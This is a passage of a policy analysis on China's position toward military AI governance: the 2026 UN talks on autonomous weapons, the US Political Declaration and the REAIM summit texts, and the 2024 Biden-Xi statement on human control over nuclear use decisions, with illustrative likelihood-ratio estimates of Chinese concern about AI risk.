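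### The text of 5 September 2026

The expert group had until 2026 to produce its elements for an instrument. It worked from a "rolling text", a draft that the Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, revised as delegations commented. In September 2025, 42 states declared themselves ready to begin negotiations based on that draft. By March 2026 the draft included a call for "context appropriate human judgment and control" over systems that "identify, select and engage" targets without human intervention, ThePrint reported. The chair already expected states to miss the Secretary-General's 2026 deadline for a treaty, and was having trouble getting agreement even on nonbinding elements.

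The March draft defines a much wider class of weapons than the one China would ban. The class would include both the radar-hunting swarm from the earlier examples and the self-learning weapon that attacks only soldiers. China can accept such a definition without contradicting itself, because since 2022 it has distinguished autonomous weapons in general from the few that it calls unacceptable. A wide definition would leave the harder question of which of these weapons to prohibit for the debate on scope.

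The group finished in the early hours of 5 September. All 128 parties agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons systems but did not publish it immediately, according to *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), an AFP report in Arab News. Human Rights Watch (2026) called the final report "significantly watered down" but noted that a record number of states now supported negotiating binding rules.

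The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* reports that the director of Stop Killer Robots accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to dilute the text. It also reports that Lex International, a Geneva group that funds work on international law, listed the key opponents of negotiations as the United States, Russia, India and Israel. China is not on that list. Both groups want a treaty and had no obvious reason to avoid criticizing China, so the omission suggests that China was at least not one of the most visible obstacles.

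By joining the consensus, China accepted the text, or at least did not veto it. It also lost part of its reason for delay. China had named two conditions in October 2025. If states now had an agreed definition, they had met one of them, and the elements for an instrument were at least a start on the other. China could still argue that the scope was unsettled. But if it had been waiting for conditions to mature, it had more reason to support negotiations in November 2026 than at any time in the previous decade.

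### The Seventh Review Conference

The CCW's parties hold a review conference every five years, and the seventh opened in Geneva on 16 November, the same week as Xi's meeting with US President Donald Trump in Shenzhen. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint appeal with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, asked governments for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* reports that seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had already proposed opening negotiations.

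The most detailed account of the week is by Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. Lex International publishes the newsletter in which it appeared, so the account comes from the pro-treaty side, but it records how the wording changed almost hour by hour:

1. Early in the week, a clear majority supported a mandate to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028.
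2. By Thursday evening the main parts of this proposal were in square brackets, which mark disputed text. Delegations had suggested "consider and formulate" in place of "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" in place of "protocol".
3. On Friday afternoon a new draft offered a "framework protocol" that would mostly codify existing law and develop further rules "where appropriate".
4. During the night the protocol became an instrument with both binding and non-binding elements.
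5. At about two in the morning the text was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
6. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

Russia forced the last of these changes. It reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to any mention of prohibitions, and delegates heard informally that Moscow had not authorized the head of its delegation to accept negotiations of any kind. The majority had made most of the earlier concessions to win over both Russia and the United States.

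The remaining decision was to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" within two years. The expert group will draft the instrument and recommend its legal status, and it could still be a binding protocol, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the decision a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, regretted a missed opportunity. Procedural disputes also prevented the conference from reviewing how states had carried out the convention, one of the tasks China had wanted it to take on.

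### Where China stood

The Guardian reported that China was among the states that supported a new protocol or were willing to accept one. A supporter argues for the mandate and resists attempts to weaken it, while a state that is merely willing to accept a protocol can stay silent while others negotiate.

Other accounts fit the Guardian's report without confirming it. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the Guardian article, gives Ukraine as its example of a state that backed a protocol or would have allowed one, and leaves China out. Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026) names the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents. Løvold describes the objections of other powers in detail but does not mention China. If the Chinese delegation had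 openly fought the mandate, it would be surprising for all three accounts to omit it. But much of the bargaining was private, and in private a delegation can let others object on its behalf.

China's statements support only the weaker half of the Guardian's description. In October 2025 and again in May 2026, its representatives favoured a binding instrument once conditions were mature. With that position, China could have accepted a protocol in November by declaring that the September text had made conditions mature enough. It could equally have welcomed two more years of work on definition and scope, since that is more or less what waiting for mature conditions means. The final mandate fit China's stated position at least as well as the original proposal did.

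### How much an abstention is worth

Sceptics can object that China risked nothing by any of this. A state can safely favour a treaty when it is sure that others will block it, and by November 2026 China could be very sure. Russia had voted against all four resolutions and the United States against the last two, and either of them could stop a protocol alone. A Chinese official with no interest in arms control could have recommended supporting the mandate because it would never pass. China would get credit from the hundred or so governments that wanted a treaty, while Russia took the blame for blocking it.

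The formula further reduces the risk to China of supporting a treaty. Most governments that claim to support a treaty they don't want run some risk that the others will agree to it. But if Russia and the United States ever dropped their objections, China could still say that states had not yet agreed on the scope and that conditions were therefore not mature.

A cooperation advocate can reply that China could have voted no with Washington and Moscow, and that this became easier when the United States changed sides in 2025. In 2024, a no vote would have aligned China with Russia, Belarus and North Korea. A year later, it would have aligned China with the United States and Israel too, and the Western governments that usually criticise China would have had to criticise their main ally as well. China kept abstaining, so its position did not simply follow that of the United States, its chief rival,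 or Russia, its closest partner among the great powers.

The reply is correct but incomplete, because it compares abstaining only with voting no. China could also have voted yes, as more than 150 states did each year. Likelihood ratios can account for all three options. The numbers below are invented, based on the assumptions that a government worried about catastrophic AI risk would be more likely to vote for such a resolution, and that many governments, whether worried or not, would abstain for reasons unrelated to that risk.

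| China's vote | Probability if its leaders are worried | Probability if they are not | Likelihood ratio | Belief that they are worried, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For | 40% | 20% | 2 | 67% |
| Abstains | 55% | 60% | 0.9 | 48% |
| Against | 5% | 20% | 0.25 | 20% |
| Known only not to be against | 95% | 80% | 1.2 | 54% |

With these numbers, an abstention changes the probability very little. The advocate is right that a vote against would have been a bad sign, but the bottom row shows that learning only that China did not vote against adds little. That is also all that is known about the October 2026 vote. If the roll call shows that China voted for negotiations, the probability should rise to 67%. If it shows another abstention, the probability should fall to slightly below its starting value. Readers who dispute the figures can substitute their own, but an abstention would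 be strong evidence of worry only if worried governments had a particular reason to abstain.

Beijing seems to have settled on a position in 2023 and repeated it, so its three abstentions should not count as three separate pieces of evidence. The repetition does show that the position is deliberate and not an accident of one year's drafting.

The best reason for a Chinese leader worried about catastrophic AI risk to abstain is that a treaty without the United States would restrain the PLA alone. Such a leader would insist on a forum that includes all the major military powers, like the CCW, and would be wary of resolutions that could lead to willing states negotiating elsewhere. This fits China's votes and its attachment to the CCW well. But a leader who wanted no treaty at all would also prefer the CCW, because any member can block an agreement there.

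Whether China sincerely wants limits on AI weapons could become clearer before 2028. Løvold concludes that states serious about protecting people from these weapons will now have to seek rules outside the CCW, where Russia would have no veto. China would then have to decide whether to take part, without relying on Russia to block an agreement. Staying out would be weak evidence of insincerity, since China's rivals would probably stay out too. Joining would be stronger evidence of sincerity, because a government that did not want limits would have much to lose by taking part.

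China could help move the CCW talks forward without waiting for other states. It says that states must first agree on definition and scope, but its own requirement that a weapon have all five characteristics is one of the obstacles to agreement on scope. Dropping even one characteristic would bring China's conditions closer to being met and would cover weapons that an army might actually want. For instance, China could accept a ban on weapons that nobody can stop, even if those weapons choose their targets well.

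## China and the US Political Declaration on military AI

The United States wrote the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, and each government decides for itself whether to endorse it. Unlike in the Geneva talks, Russia has no veto, so China could not praise the declaration in public and count on Moscow to stop it. China had to decide whether to join, and it chose not to.

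China's responses to the Declaration and three comparable texts are a better guide to its reasons than its absence from the Declaration alone, which looks like indifference to the dangers of military AI. Governments adopted the other three texts between 2023 and 2026, at summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). China endorsed one of them and declined two, and the United States declined the last.

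### What endorsing states agree to do

Steene and Jenks (2023), in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, reproduce the final text of November 2023 with a commentary. Steene, a Pentagon adviser on autonomous weapons, helped to develop it. He and Jenks, a legal adviser to the US Army, emphasise that it is not legally binding and adds nothing to states' existing obligations. It applies to all military AI, from weapons to payroll software. Under its ten measures, states should:

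- A: have their armed forces adopt and implement these principles
- B: take steps such as legal reviews to keep their use of AI within the laws of war, and consider using AI to protect civilians better
- C: have senior officials oversee the development and deployment of high-consequence systems, including weapons
- D: minimise unintended bias
- E: ensure that the people involved exercise "appropriate care"
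- F: develop systems with methods, data and documentation that their own defence personnel can understand and audit
- G: train the people who use or approve these systems to know their limits and not to trust them reflexively
- H: give each system explicit, well-defined uses
- I: test systems throughout their lives, and check that those which keep learning have not lost critical safety features
- J: put safeguards in place against failures, such as the ability to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways

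Endorsing states also commit to announce their support, release "appropriate information" about how they implement the measures, continue discussions with one another and promote the measures to other governments.

Measures I and J are the most relevant to catastrophic AI risk because they address machines that change while in use or stop doing what their operators intended. China had already asked for more than this in 2021, when it wrote that people must be able to suspend a weapon at any time, so disagreement with measure J is unlikely to be why it stayed out of the declaration. In CNAS's *The US and 30 Other Nations Agree to Set Guardrails*, the researcher Lauren Kahn calls the measures "common sense agreements that everyone would agree to". If she is right, endorsing them is weak evidence of what a government fears, and a refusal probably has some cause other than the measures.

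The United States had to change much less than any other country to meet the Declaration's terms. Steene and Jenks trace measure D to the Pentagon's own ethical principles for AI and cite the reviews in its directive on autonomous weapons as an example of measure C. To endorse the Declaration, China would have had to adopt standards modelled on its main rival's and recommend them to other countries.

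### The nuclear clause that disappeared

The United States released an earlier version of the declaration at the first REAIM summit in The Hague on 16 February 2023. Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy* lists its 12 guidelines. One was that governments should keep people in control of "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on using nuclear weapons. Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say* called this a central proposal, but the declaration no longer included it by November.

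Steene and Jenks do not explain the omission. CNAS reports that the United States had also asked other nations to agree to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, so the US had not abandoned that goal. The final Declaration did not commit its endorsers to keeping nuclear weapons under human control, so China's absence from it cannot have been a refusal to make that commitment.

The November version also loosened other wording. In February, personnel were to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase in line with the Pentagon's weapons policy, while in November they needed only "appropriate care". The February version required states to build systems that they could disengage or deactivate, but in November deactivation became one example of a suitable safeguard. The radar-hunting swarm with no recall would have failed the February guideline, but it might satisfy the November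 one if it had another safeguard, such as a self-destruct timer. The November version also dropped a reference to exports of military AI.

These changes made the Declaration easier to join. If China had objected mainly to strict wording, it had less reason to stay out in November than in February.

### Who joined, and what Washington says now

Vice President Kamala Harris announced on 1 November 2023 that 32 states had endorsed the declaration. Two weeks later the total was 45, and Wang noted in *US-led AI declaration on responsible military use sees 45 countries join* that China was absent. By March 2024, when the endorsers held their first plenary meeting, the total was 54, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). A few more may have joined since.

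China has not endorsed the Declaration. Some web pages list it as an endorser, probably through confusion with the "call to action" from the same summit in The Hague, which China did endorse. Russia, India and Pakistan are also missing from the list that the U.S. State Department (2023) published that November. Even with 54 endorsers, the Declaration has the support of well under a third of the world's governments.

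The Trump administration has shown little interest in the Declaration. The United States' *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025), prepared for the UN First Committee in October 2025, does not mention it. The statement claims that the United States continues "to set the global gold standard for responsible military use of AI" and rejects all attempts by international bodies to assert global governance over AI. The State Department had already reorganised in the summer of 2025, merging the arms control bureau that had published the Declaration into a new one, according to DiNanno's (2026) Senate testimony. None of this amounts to withdrawal, but if China endorsed the Declaration now, it would be joining an American initiative that US officials no longer promote.

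### What Chinese officials have said, and what others say for them

Chinese officials have said very little about the Declaration itself. The nearest thing to a stated reason comes from remarks by Tan Jian, China's representative in The Hague, at the summit where the United States unveiled it. *U.S., China, other nations urge 'responsible' use of military AI* (Sterling, 2023) reports that Tan urged governments to reject the pursuit of "absolute military advantage and hegemony through AI" and to use the United Nations instead. He also opposed artificial barriers to science and technology, according to *China urges unity of all nations for 'responsible' use of military AI* (2023) by the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN.

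Officials were no more specific after the later summits. In *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on September 11, 2024* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2024), a Chinese broadcaster asked about the Seoul summit, which had ended the day before. Mao listed five Chinese principles, claimed that they had been well recognised by other parties, and did not mention the blueprint that China had declined to endorse. The state newspaper Global Times complained in *Chinese delegation elaborates on China's principles of AI governance at summit* (2024) that foreign media had "hyped" the refusal, but it neither denied the refusal nor gave a reason for it.

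China's submission to the UN on the opportunities and challenges of military AI, *中国根据联大第 79/239(2024)号决议就人工智能军事应用机遇和挑战问题提交的文件*, calls for the same five principles: prudence and responsibility, a people-centred approach, AI for good, agile governance and multilateralism. Under prudence, China wrote that major powers should not use AI to seek absolute military advantage or damage other countries' reasonable security interests. Under the people-centred approach, it wanted people to control "relevant" weapon systems. The word "relevant" leaves open which systems it meant.

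Li Chijiang repeated these points when he led China's delegation to the third summit in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* translates the Foreign Ministry's summary of his remarks. Li said China would continue "military intelligentization", its term for building AI into the armed forces, while avoiding an arms race and keeping its policy transparent. He also asked for governance frameworks based on broad consensus. The summary does not include a reason for China's decision to decline the summit's text.

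People who do not speak for the government have given much blunter explanations. Geopolitechs also translates Jin Liang, a reporter for the Communist Party newspaper Beijing Daily. Jin wrote that China doubted vague principles such as "responsible use", that the text did nothing to offset the lead of countries that had started early, and that it could entrench Western dominance. He added that China was catching up quickly and needed to preserve strategic space to develop and deploy military AI. Jin accused the United States of refusing in order to keep its own freedom of action, a motive very close to the one he approved of in China's case.

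Zhu Rongsheng and Su Shi (2023), writing for a Tsinghua University research centre after the summit in The Hague, argued that the United States and Europe build "soft rules" to gain an advantage. The analysts Wang consulted thought that China was more interested in multilateral discussions than in limiting its military options. All these views are plausible, but China has not officially given any of them as its reason.

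### The same choice at three summits

The Netherlands and South Korea started the REAIM summits, so the summits can show how China treats similar texts that the United States did not write.

| Text | Date | Endorsing states | China | United States | Clause on nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call to action, The Hague | February 2023 | 57 of 80 attending | Yes | Yes | No |
| Political Declaration, final version | November 2023 | 32 at first, 54 by March 2024 | No | Yes | No, dropped since February |
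| Blueprint for Action, Seoul | September 2024 | 63 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pathways to Action, A Coruña | February 2026 | 35 of 85 attending, 45 later | No | No | No |

China's endorsement in The Hague is weaker evidence than it looks. Boulanin reports in *Governing the impact of artificial intelligence on international peace and security* that the organisers listed every state as an endorser unless it opted out, and that they circulated the final text very late. China could therefore have joined by doing nothing. Some delegations complained that a small, mainly Western group had drafted the text, and several observers thought it went no further than 11 principles on autonomous weapons that the CCW's members, including China, had accepted in 2019. However, India, Brazil and South Africa did opt out, so a large non-Western country could stay off the list, and CGTN openly reported China's signature.

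In Seoul, endorsing governments agreed on 20 actions. China declined to endorse them, as did other participants including India and Israel (Palayer and Bruun 2025, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*). Russia's exclusion from Seoul doesn't explain why China changed its position after The Hague, because the organisers had not invited Russia to The Hague either.

The Seoul text also contained the nuclear clause, which was worded broadly, like the guideline that the United States had dropped from the Declaration. That guideline covered the actions critical to informing and executing a decision on nuclear use. Informing a decision could include interpreting radar and satellite warnings, and executing it could include sending the order to missile crews. A government might want software to help with such work but still insist that only its leader may order an attack,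 so it could reasonably accept a promise about the decision alone and refuse the broader one.

The A Coruña text (REAIM 2026) has no nuclear clause but comes closest to the concerns of AI safety writers. In it, states recognised that military AI may bring risks "including miscalculation, bias, loss of control or escalation". They also said that capabilities might advance faster than the methods for checking them, and mentioned artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most tasks) and superintelligence (AI that far exceeds them). They encouraged audit trails, incident reports, arrangements for communicating in a crisis and the voluntary sharing of information about national oversight.

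Support had fallen by the 2026 summit in A Coruña. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* reports 35 endorsers at the close. The list in *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, later grew to 45, including Britain, France and Pakistan, which all have nuclear weapons. *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), from the Singapore research institute RSIS, confirms that China and the United States both endorsed the 2023 call in The Hague. Dawn's report that China had declined the texts of both earlier summits is therefore wrong about The Hague.

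### Four explanations

China may have stayed out of the declaration because it disliked that the US wrote it, preferred UN forums, objected to particular clauses or was unwilling to accept limits. None of these reasons explains all of its choices equally well.

| Explanation | The Hague: endorsed | Declaration: declined | Seoul: declined | A Coruña: declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dislike of US authorship | Consistent | Explains it | Explains little | Does not explain it |
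| Preference for UN forums | Inconsistent, unless China merely failed to opt out | Explains it | Explains it | Explains it |
| Objection to particular clauses | Consistent | Explains it only if China disliked releasing information | Explains it, if the nuclear clause was the problem | Explains it only if China disliked sharing information |
| Unwillingness to be limited | Consistent, since the text was weak | Explains it in part | Explains it | Explains it |

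American authorship is a good explanation for China's decision not to endorse the Declaration. Endorsing it would have meant promoting rules based on Pentagon policy while Chinese diplomats were accusing unnamed countries of seeking hegemony through AI. But American authorship explains less about the Seoul summit, which South Korea, Kenya, the Netherlands, Singapore and Britain hosted. South Korea had planned regional consultations in response to complaints about the drafting in The Hague, yet China declined the Seoul text, which was supposed to be drafted more inclusively, after endorsing the Hague one. The explanation doesn't work at all for China's decision to stay out at A Coruña, because the United States stayed out too. A broader suspicion of Western rules would still apply there, but it would also have applied in The Hague, where China endorsed the text.

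The preference for the UN is better supported because Chinese officials have repeatedly stated it and acted on it. The Netherlands and South Korea also sponsored the General Assembly's resolutions on military AI, and China probably voted for the one adopted in December 2025. That resolution led to informal exchanges in Geneva in June 2026, where China's disarmament ambassador set out its proposals, according to Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026). China took part in this UN process but declined to endorse the list of 20 actions drawn up outside it, although the sponsors were the same and the subject was much the same. The comparison is imperfect, since a resolution that arranges discussions commits a government to less than a list of actions does.

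China's preference for the UN is not a firm rule. Tan asked countries to work through the UN at the same summit where China endorsed a non-UN text. In November 2023 China also signed the Bletchley Declaration on civilian AI, which Britain had organised outside the UN. China seems to make exceptions when a text is vague enough or its subject is civilian.

The explanation that China objected to particular clauses is strongest for the Seoul text, which had a clause on nuclear weapons. No nuclear-armed state likes outsiders to set conditions on its arsenal. RSIS notes that in 2025 every nuclear-armed state voted against or abstained on a General Assembly resolution about the risks of combining AI with nuclear weapons. That includes the United States, which had accepted the Seoul clause a year earlier. But neither the final Declaration nor the A Coruña text had a nuclear clause, so China must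 have had some other reason for declining them.

China may object to the provisions on disclosure. Endorsers of the Declaration promised to release information, and those in A Coruña encouraged states to share it. A secretive military could dislike both, although the drafters let each state decide what was appropriate or consistent with its national security. China may also object to what the texts leave out. In The Hague and A Coruña, its officials called on countries to stop pursuing absolute military advantage, but the Declaration contains nothing like that.

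China's unwillingness to be limited is the only explanation that fits all four choices without ad hoc exceptions. China accepted the weakest text and declined the ones with more practical content. Jin's remark about strategic space and the condition China attaches to a treaty on autonomous weapons both support this interpretation. India, which has no comparable rivalry with the United States, opted out in The Hague, was missing from the 2023 list of the Declaration's endorsers and stayed out in Seoul and A Coruña. This suggests a rising military power can want to keep its options open regardless of who writes the text.

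Unwillingness to be limited fits China's choices so well partly because the explanation is flexible. Someone who believes it can say that China signs weak texts and refuses strong ones, and then judge each text's strength by whether China signed. The Declaration is harder to explain this way, because its measures are voluntary, most describe things a competent army would do anyway, and China would have lost hardly any freedom by endorsing them. Another motive probably contributed to China's refusal, most likely dislike of American authorship.

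A combination of reasons is therefore more likely than a single one. China appears to prefer the UN as a forum and to want freedom to build military AI. American authorship seems to have been a further obstacle in 2023, and the nuclear clause another in 2024. China's leaders could have all of these motives and still care about catastrophic AI risk.

### What the American refusal changes

At A Coruña, China and the United States both declined to endorse a voluntary text in which other states recognised the risk of loss of control. If China's refusal implies that its leaders do not fear that risk, the US refusal implies the same about the Trump administration. A China hawk can consistently accept both conclusions, but then the refusals give no reason to think that Beijing is less concerned than Washington.

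In their statement of October 2025, American officials claimed to lead the world in using military AI responsibly but rejected global governance of it, which shows that a government can separate responsible use from international commitments. Chinese officials make a similar claim about their own prudence, though they praise multilateral rules. Both claims can be checked only by looking at what the armed forces build and how they control it, not by looking at signatures.

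The United States endorsed the voluntary texts from the REAIM summits on military AI in 2023 and 2024 but declined in 2026, after a change of president, even though AI had not become less dangerous. Endorsement seems to depend heavily on a government's general attitude to international agreements, which makes it a poor measure of concern about AI risk. The same presumably applies to China's endorsement in The Hague, so it gives advocates of cooperation little evidence of Chinese concern.

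Suppose, for illustration, that a major military power had a 70% chance of declining the A Coruña text if its leaders feared catastrophic AI risk and an 80% chance if they did not. The likelihood ratio would then be about 0.9, and China's refusal would lower the probability that its leaders are worried from 50% to only 47%.

China's refusal in Seoul deserves more weight because declining the blueprint was less common, with the United States and 62 other governments endorsing it, and because China had already endorsed the earlier call to action. If worried governments had a 40% chance of declining and unworried ones 60%, a 50% belief that China is worried would fall to 40%. The blueprint also included a voluntary promise of human control over nuclear weapons. China accepted a narrower version of that promise with Biden in Lima that November, which greatly weakens the hawkish argument that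 the drop should be larger because a worried government would have accepted the promise in Seoul.

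## The 2024 Biden–Xi statement on nuclear weapons

Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima on 16 November 2024 that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. China had never said so before, according to NHPR's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024). How much the statement reveals about China's concern over catastrophic AI risk depends on what it covers and whether China gave anything up by accepting it.

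### More than a year of negotiation

The American request dates from at least June 2023, when Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, gave a speech on nuclear policy. Deccan Herald's *US will try to bring China into arms control talks* reports that the White House would seek a global accord under which AI could never authorise the use of nuclear weapons without a human in the decision loop. Sullivan also promised in the speech to try again to bring China into arms control talks. The United States, Britain and France had already pledged in 2022 to keep people in control of nuclear decisions, and in May 2024 a State Department official publicly invited China and Russia to do the same.

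American and Chinese officials held separate talks on arms control and AI. Arms control officials met in Washington in November 2023. China suspended further arms control talks in July 2024 in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan, but the AI channel survived. Sullivan recalled in PBS's *Fmr. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on China, the US* that Biden and Xi had agreed to the AI channel at their November 2023 summit in Woodside, California, after he and his Chinese counterpart had done preparatory work. Diplomats and experts met in Geneva in May 2024. Sullivan writes that this session produced no significant results, though the two sides identified critical areas of risk that needed more work.

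Treating the nuclear sentence as an AI matter may have made it easier for China to accept. China has long resisted arms control talks with countries that have far more warheads. In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024), Sullivan told reporters in Lima that arms control concerns how many weapons a country has and where it deploys them, while risk reduction is about avoiding mistakes and miscalculation. China could therefore agree to the sentence without discussing the size of its arsenal or resuming the talks it had suspended.

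In his later essay, Sullivan admits that the statement may sound like "diplomatic low-hanging fruit", since hardly any reasonable person wants AI to control nuclear weapons. But he says it took more than a year to negotiate, because Chinese officials are sceptical of American proposals to reduce risk and because Russia had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies, so an agreement with Washington would expose a difference between Beijing and Moscow. GZERO's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* (2024) also mentions "months of reported resistance".

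Sullivan is the main source for this history, because Chinese officials have described the outcome but said little about the bargaining. He negotiated the agreement and has an interest in making it look hard-won. When a reporter in Lima asked how Beijing's position had changed since Seoul, he said he couldn't speak for its decision-making and added only that the two sides now had an agreement they had not had at Woodside.

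### What each government published

The US and Chinese governments each published their own readout of the meeting, and Presidents Biden and Xi did not sign a joint document. Pekingnology's *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima* reprints both readouts. China's Foreign Ministry soon added a fuller account by its spokesperson, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024).

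| Subject | White House readout | Chinese readout | Chinese spokesperson's overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI risk and safety | "address the risks of AI systems, improve AI safety" | Nothing | "deal with risks of AI systems, make AI safer" |
| Benefits of AI | "promote AI for good for all" | "promote AI for good and for all" | "promote AI for good and for all" |
| Nuclear weapons | "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Same words | Same words |
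| Military AI in general | Develop it "in a prudent and responsible manner" | Nothing | "adopt a prudent and responsible attitude" |

The Chinese readout includes the nuclear sentence and the benefits of AI but omits the American language on AI risk and military AI. China did not reject that language, since the spokesperson's overview contains both missing passages in nearly the same words. The omission may still reflect what China chose to emphasize, because the readout is the text that Chinese state media carried.

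The nuclear sentence does not mention AI in any of the three documents, but its place in a passage about AI implies that it refers to AI. Xinhua's *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024) made this explicit by reporting that humans, "instead of AI", should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Lowy Institute's *Reading between the lines* connects the sentence's importance to Russia's nuclear threats, which would make it a statement about nuclear restraint generally. But Xinhua's wording shows that the Chinese state presented it as a statement about AI.

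The Chinese readout, as reported by Han and Yang of Xinhua, contains another ambiguity. The phrase *weichi you renlei kongzhi hewuqi shiyong de jueding* can mean that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Grammatically, it can also mean that the two countries should uphold a decision that people control the use of nuclear weapons, which would extend to the launch itself. China's official English translation has the narrower meaning, so that reading is safer to rely on.

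Later descriptions have made the statement sound firmer than it was. Reuters' *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (2024) called it an agreement, as did Sullivan. He went further in the PBS interview, saying the two countries had agreed "as a matter of policy" never to hand the decision to an AI. In the readouts, the presidents affirmed or stressed a "need". They did not announce a policy, promise to change any system or arrange for verification. The statement also did not commit Biden's successor in practice, since Sullivan said he had received no assurances from Trump's team.

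### From the first radar signal to the launch

A government that believes it is under nuclear attack goes through several steps before it retaliates, and AI could be used in each of them. The table compares the Lima wording with the broader wording that China declined in Seoul, which covers all actions critical to "informing and executing" a decision on nuclear use.

| Step | What happens | Does the Lima wording cover it? | Does the Seoul wording cover it? |
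|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Satellites and radars detect a possible missile launch | No | Yes, if the decision depends on it |
| Analysis | Officers or software judge whether the signals are an attack, and on what target | No | Yes |
| Advice | Staff or software present the leader with options and a deadline | No | Yes |
| Decision | The leader orders a nuclear strike or refuses to | Yes | Yes |
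| Transmission | The order goes to missile crews, who check that it is genuine | No | Yes |
| Launch | The crews fire | Not clearly | Yes |

The Lima wording thus covers one of the six steps. China could let AI run its early-warning network, identify incoming missiles and recommend a response without contradicting the statement, as long as a person gave the order.

A mistake is most likely to begin in the steps that the statement's wording does not cover. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched several missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged this to be a false alarm and reported it as one. His role was to analyze the warning, not to decide on retaliation. If software had replaced him, Soviet leaders would still have controlled that decision, but they might have made it believing that missiles were on their way.

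The Lima wording therefore does little to prevent a nuclear war that starts with a faulty AI warning. A leader who has ten minutes to decide, and whose only information is an AI system's high-confidence warning of an attack, still formally controls the decision. But his control is a much weaker safeguard than that of a leader whose officers have checked the warning independently.

It is also unclear whether the decision to use nuclear weapons can be made in advance. Suppose a leader orders that missiles should launch automatically if sensors detect nuclear explosions on the country's territory and nobody in the high command answers. One could argue that a human controlled the decision, because the leader made it when he gave the order. One could equally argue that the decision happens at launch, when no human is involved. The autonomy criterion in China's proposed weapons ban had the same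 problem, because whether a weapon met it depended on when a task begins.

### What China gave up

Many would say that China conceded almost nothing in the statement. Only the Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs, can authorise a nuclear strike, and China has traditionally stored most of its warheads apart from their missiles. Since the Communist Party does not let its own generals decide on nuclear war, it is very unlikely to let software decide.

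China's declared nuclear policy supports this view. Since its first test in 1964, China has promised never to be the first to use nuclear weapons. Xie reports in *China underlines 'no first use' nuclear weapons policy* that Ambassador Li Song restated the pledge at the UN in 2022. China repeated it in its arms control white paper of November 2025. A country that intends to survive an attack and retaliate afterwards can take hours or days to respond, so it doesn't need a machine that decides in seconds.

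Sullivan nearly conceded the point when he told reporters that he did not believe there was an imminent risk of anyone handing control of nuclear weapons to AI. He worried that two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to agree on "basically anything" in these areas, and he saw the sentence as a basic principle to build on.

### A larger and faster arsenal

The opposing argument is that China's nuclear forces are changing in ways that could make automation more attractive. If so, a promise that was easy to keep when China's arsenal was small and in storage will become harder to keep.

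The growth of China's arsenal is well established. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) independently estimated that China had about 410 warheads in January 2023 and about 600 two years later. In 2021 independent researchers found roughly 300 new missile silos in satellite photographs of northern and western China. In November 2025 the US delegate told the UN First Committee that China was conducting the largest nuclear build-up since the end of the Cold War, according to an automatic transcript (United Nations, *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting*, 2025). Xie notes that observers understood Xi's call for a "strong system of strategic deterrence", in his 2022 report to the party congress, as a reference to a bigger arsenal.

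A larger arsenal does not have to be a faster one, so the evidence for launch on warning is a separate matter. Under launch on warning, a country fires as soon as its sensors show that enemy missiles are on their way, before any of them land. The Pentagon's annual reports on the Chinese military claim that China is moving towards such a posture, which they call "early warning counterstrike". Several facts from other sources fit the claim:

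- In a 2013 textbook on strategy, researchers at the PLA's Academy of Military Science wrote that China could launch after confirming an enemy nuclear launch but before the warheads exploded.
- China's 2015 defence white paper listed better strategic early warning and faster reaction among the goals for its nuclear forces.
- In 2019 President Vladimir Putin said that Russia was helping China to build a system for detecting missile attacks.
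- In 2024 SIPRI judged that China might have begun to keep a small number of warheads on missiles in peacetime.

The silos are also consistent with a plan to launch on warning, because an enemy can find and destroy a fixed silo, which gives its owner a reason to fire the missile before that happens. But most of this evidence has other explanations. Empty silos could force an enemy to waste warheads, and early warning also lets a country move its leaders and mobile missiles to safety. The evidence that China is acquiring the means to launch on warning is stronger than the evidence that its leaders have decided to do so.

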